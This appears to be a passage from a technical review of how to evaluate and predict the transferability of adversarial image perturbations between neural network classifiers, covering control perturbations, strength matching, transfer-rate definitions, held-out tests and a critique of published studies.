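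Later attempts to predict transfer from the models have been less successful. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests whether similarity scores between networks correlate with attack success. It found a possible correlation for AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet models but none for ResNet and RegNet models, and no attack gave a consistent correlation across all of them. AlexNet had some of the highest correlations, with PGD and FGSM, but the success rates of perturbations transferred from it differed by only 7 percentage points, so even a perfect correlation would have predicted only small differences in transfer.

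*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) addresses the harder problem of predicting whether a particular perturbed image will fool a particular target. It concludes, from tests with several datasets and levels of attacker knowledge, that this is practically impossible without full knowledge of the target's parameters. It also concludes that transfer poses little threat to real systems, but this does not follow if an attacker can try more than once. At a transfer rate of 40%, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success.

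### Controls for structure

Averages may still be predictable, so a structural measure could be useful for comparing attacks. To test one, an evaluator needs altered copies of each perturbation that keep some properties and destroy others:

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every sign | All norms and all structural measures | The direction of the first-order effect |
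| Randomise the phases | Power spectrum, spectral entropy, RMSE | Layout, largest pixel value, agreement with any gradient |
| Shuffle the pixels | All norms, sparsity, coverage | Power spectrum, smoothness, connected regions |

Phase randomisation keeps the size of every Fourier coefficient, gives it a new random angle, gives its mirror image the opposite angle and transforms back. Adding the same random angle in all three colour channels preserves the relation between them.

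The comparison should hold the RMSE fixed rather than the ℓ∞ norm. Nearly all entries of an FGSM perturbation are +16 or −16. After randomisation, they roughly follow a bell curve with the same RMSE, so about 32% of them exceed 16 in magnitude. Clipping those to ±16 would lower the RMSE to about 11.5.

Suppose low-frequency perturbations fool a target on 50% of images and unrestricted ones fool it on 35%. If the phase-randomised copies succeed on 20% and 5%, the 15-point gap remains even though the copies keep only the spectrum of the surrogate's perturbations. This target may then be more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones. If both kinds of copy succeed on 5%, the advantage depends on phase and the spectrum alone does not explain it.

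Cho and colleagues used pixel shuffling for a different purpose, to find how many of the simple patterns in a PGD perturbation stand out from noise. They compared the strengths of its patterns with those of a shuffled copy and with two reference levels from random matrix theory. The median number of patterns was about 31 above one level and 23 above the other. On ten images, the strongest 31 patterns held 71% of the energy. Beyond the leading patterns, the real and shuffled perturbations looked increasingly alike. They warn that these counts are not a significance test.

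The comparison with shuffled copies shows that the perturbation has structure, but testing whether that structure affects a model would require running the shuffled copies through a model as well. Cho and colleagues also repeated the attack from different random starting points and measured how much the leading patterns overlapped beyond what chance would produce. This excess overlap peaked at about 45 patterns. Making the same measurement with perturbations from two different surrogates would be more informative about transfer. Cho and colleagues leave tests on face encoders not used in the attack to future work.

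### Matching strength

A structural measure can seem to predict transfer merely because it tracks the strength of the attack, so the perturbations being compared must be matched for strength. The usual way is to give them the same ℓ∞ budget, but this is the weakest control because their RMSE can still differ widely. Matching RMSE removes the effect of size. Perturbations can instead be matched by their effect on the surrogate, which removes differences in how well each attack worked on the model it was made for.

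Duhme and colleagues matched the effect by setting every ε at the point where accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. They point out that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify the choice by looking at a few images. An evaluator could use their method for transfer too, but would still have to account for RMSE.

Comparing attacks at equal success rates instead of at a fixed budget can reverse the conclusion about which are more visible. At a fixed budget, attacks that transfer better tend to be more visible. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks then scored better on almost all measures of visible quality, because they needed a smaller budget to reach the same success rate.

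Their success rate is an average over the surrogate and seven targets, so attacks with the same average can transfer differently. An average of 60% could mean 100% on the surrogate and 54% on the targets, or 80% on the surrogate and 57% on the targets. Including the surrogate slightly favours attacks that fit it closely.

The way of counting successes matters for the same reason. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability, because a joint probability also depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works on the surrogate. Suppose two attacks each perturb 100 images:

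| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the surrogate | 90 | 50 |
| Fools both models | 45 | 30 |
| Joint rate | 45% | 30% |
| Conditional rate | 50% | 60% |

Attack A has the higher joint rate and B the higher conditional rate. But the conditional rate can also be biased. The 50 images on which B fooled the surrogate may be the easy ones, close to both models' decision boundaries. Comparing the attacks only on images where both fooled the surrogate would reduce this bias.

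### Attacks and models held out from the fit

A correlation found on one set of attacks may not hold for others, so a predictor needs to be tested on attacks and models that weren't used to choose or fit it. Splitting the images at random is not enough. Zhao and colleagues' classifier could often identify the attack from the perturbed image, so a regression might use the perturbation's structure to identify the attack and then predict that attack's average transfer rate. It would then do well on new images from the same attacks but fail on a new attack.

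A better test would fit two regressions to the same data. The first would predict transfer success from RMSE and the rise in the surrogate's loss, and the second would add the structural measure. The measure is useful only if the second regression predicts better for attacks, surrogates and targets left out of the data used for fitting.

Zheng and colleagues have already implemented 30 transfer attacks in one software pipeline, which provides much of what this test needs. Most of these attacks change one part of the same basic iterative method, such as the image transformation or the gradient calculation. Leaving out a whole family of related attacks would therefore be a stricter test than leaving out one attack at a time. The test should also cover several perturbation budgets (ε). Zheng and colleagues found that attacks aimed at semantically meaningful changes generally need larger budgets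 to stay effective, so the ranking of attacks can change with ε.

### How the published tests compare

None of the main published links between a measure and transfer meets all of these conditions. The table includes gradient alignment for comparison.

| Source | Measure | Attacks compared | Strength matched? | Correlation with transfer? | Held-out test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Frequency band | One main algorithm, four kinds of mask | ℓ∞ budget only | No | No |
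| Dabouei and colleagues | Smoothness | One algorithm, several blurs | Peak change only | No | No |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | Entropy, coverage, largest region, elongation | 4 | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Interaction | One algorithm, varied settings | Yes, ℓ2 norm | Yes | No |
| Curl and colleagues | ℓ2 norm, PSNR, SSIM | 7 | No, five ℓ∞ budgets pooled | Yes, near zero | No |
| Demontis and colleagues | Gradient alignment | One algorithm, many model pairs | ℓ2 budget | Yes | No |

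*Adversarial Wear and Tear* describes its structural comparison as "quantitative evidence of improved transferability and stealth" but doesn't compute a correlation. Its published averages for the four attacks give a Pearson correlation between entropy and transfer rate of about 0.85 on one dataset and 0.89 on the other. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.95 when there are four points. The success rate on the surrogate, the simpler explanation suggested earlier, correlates with transfer rate about as strongly, at 0.89 and 0.88.

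Wang and colleagues took more care over strength than the other structural studies. They note that comparing interactions across perturbations of different sizes would be unfair, so they altered the momentum attack. The original accumulates past gradients, which makes the perturbation's size hard to control, while their version averages them. Their proof that momentum reduces interaction therefore applies to the averaging version, not to the attack most researchers use. They also fitted a separate line to each surrogate–target pair. A line fitted to one pair may not work for another, and the experiment did not test this.

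A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that regresses transfer on measures of frequency or layout, but it could have missed one. The closest is the medical-imaging study by Curl and colleagues, which mostly measures the size of the distortion. For transformers alone, its correlations between success and distortion were all between -0.11 and 0.11.

That experiment was likely to give a near-zero result even if the measures do predict transfer. In 980 of the 3,500 combinations, or 28%, the surrogate and the target were the same model, so those results don't measure transfer. Pooling the datasets also added variation unrelated to the perturbations. For CNNs, for example, the average transfer rate was 53% on chest X-rays and 95% on skin lesions.

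Six of the seven attacks had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, which leaves almost no variation for a measure to explain. The seventh, an ensemble attack, reached 92.3%. It combined gradients from all the surrogates in a family and was tested on models of the same family, so the target was apparently one of those surrogates.
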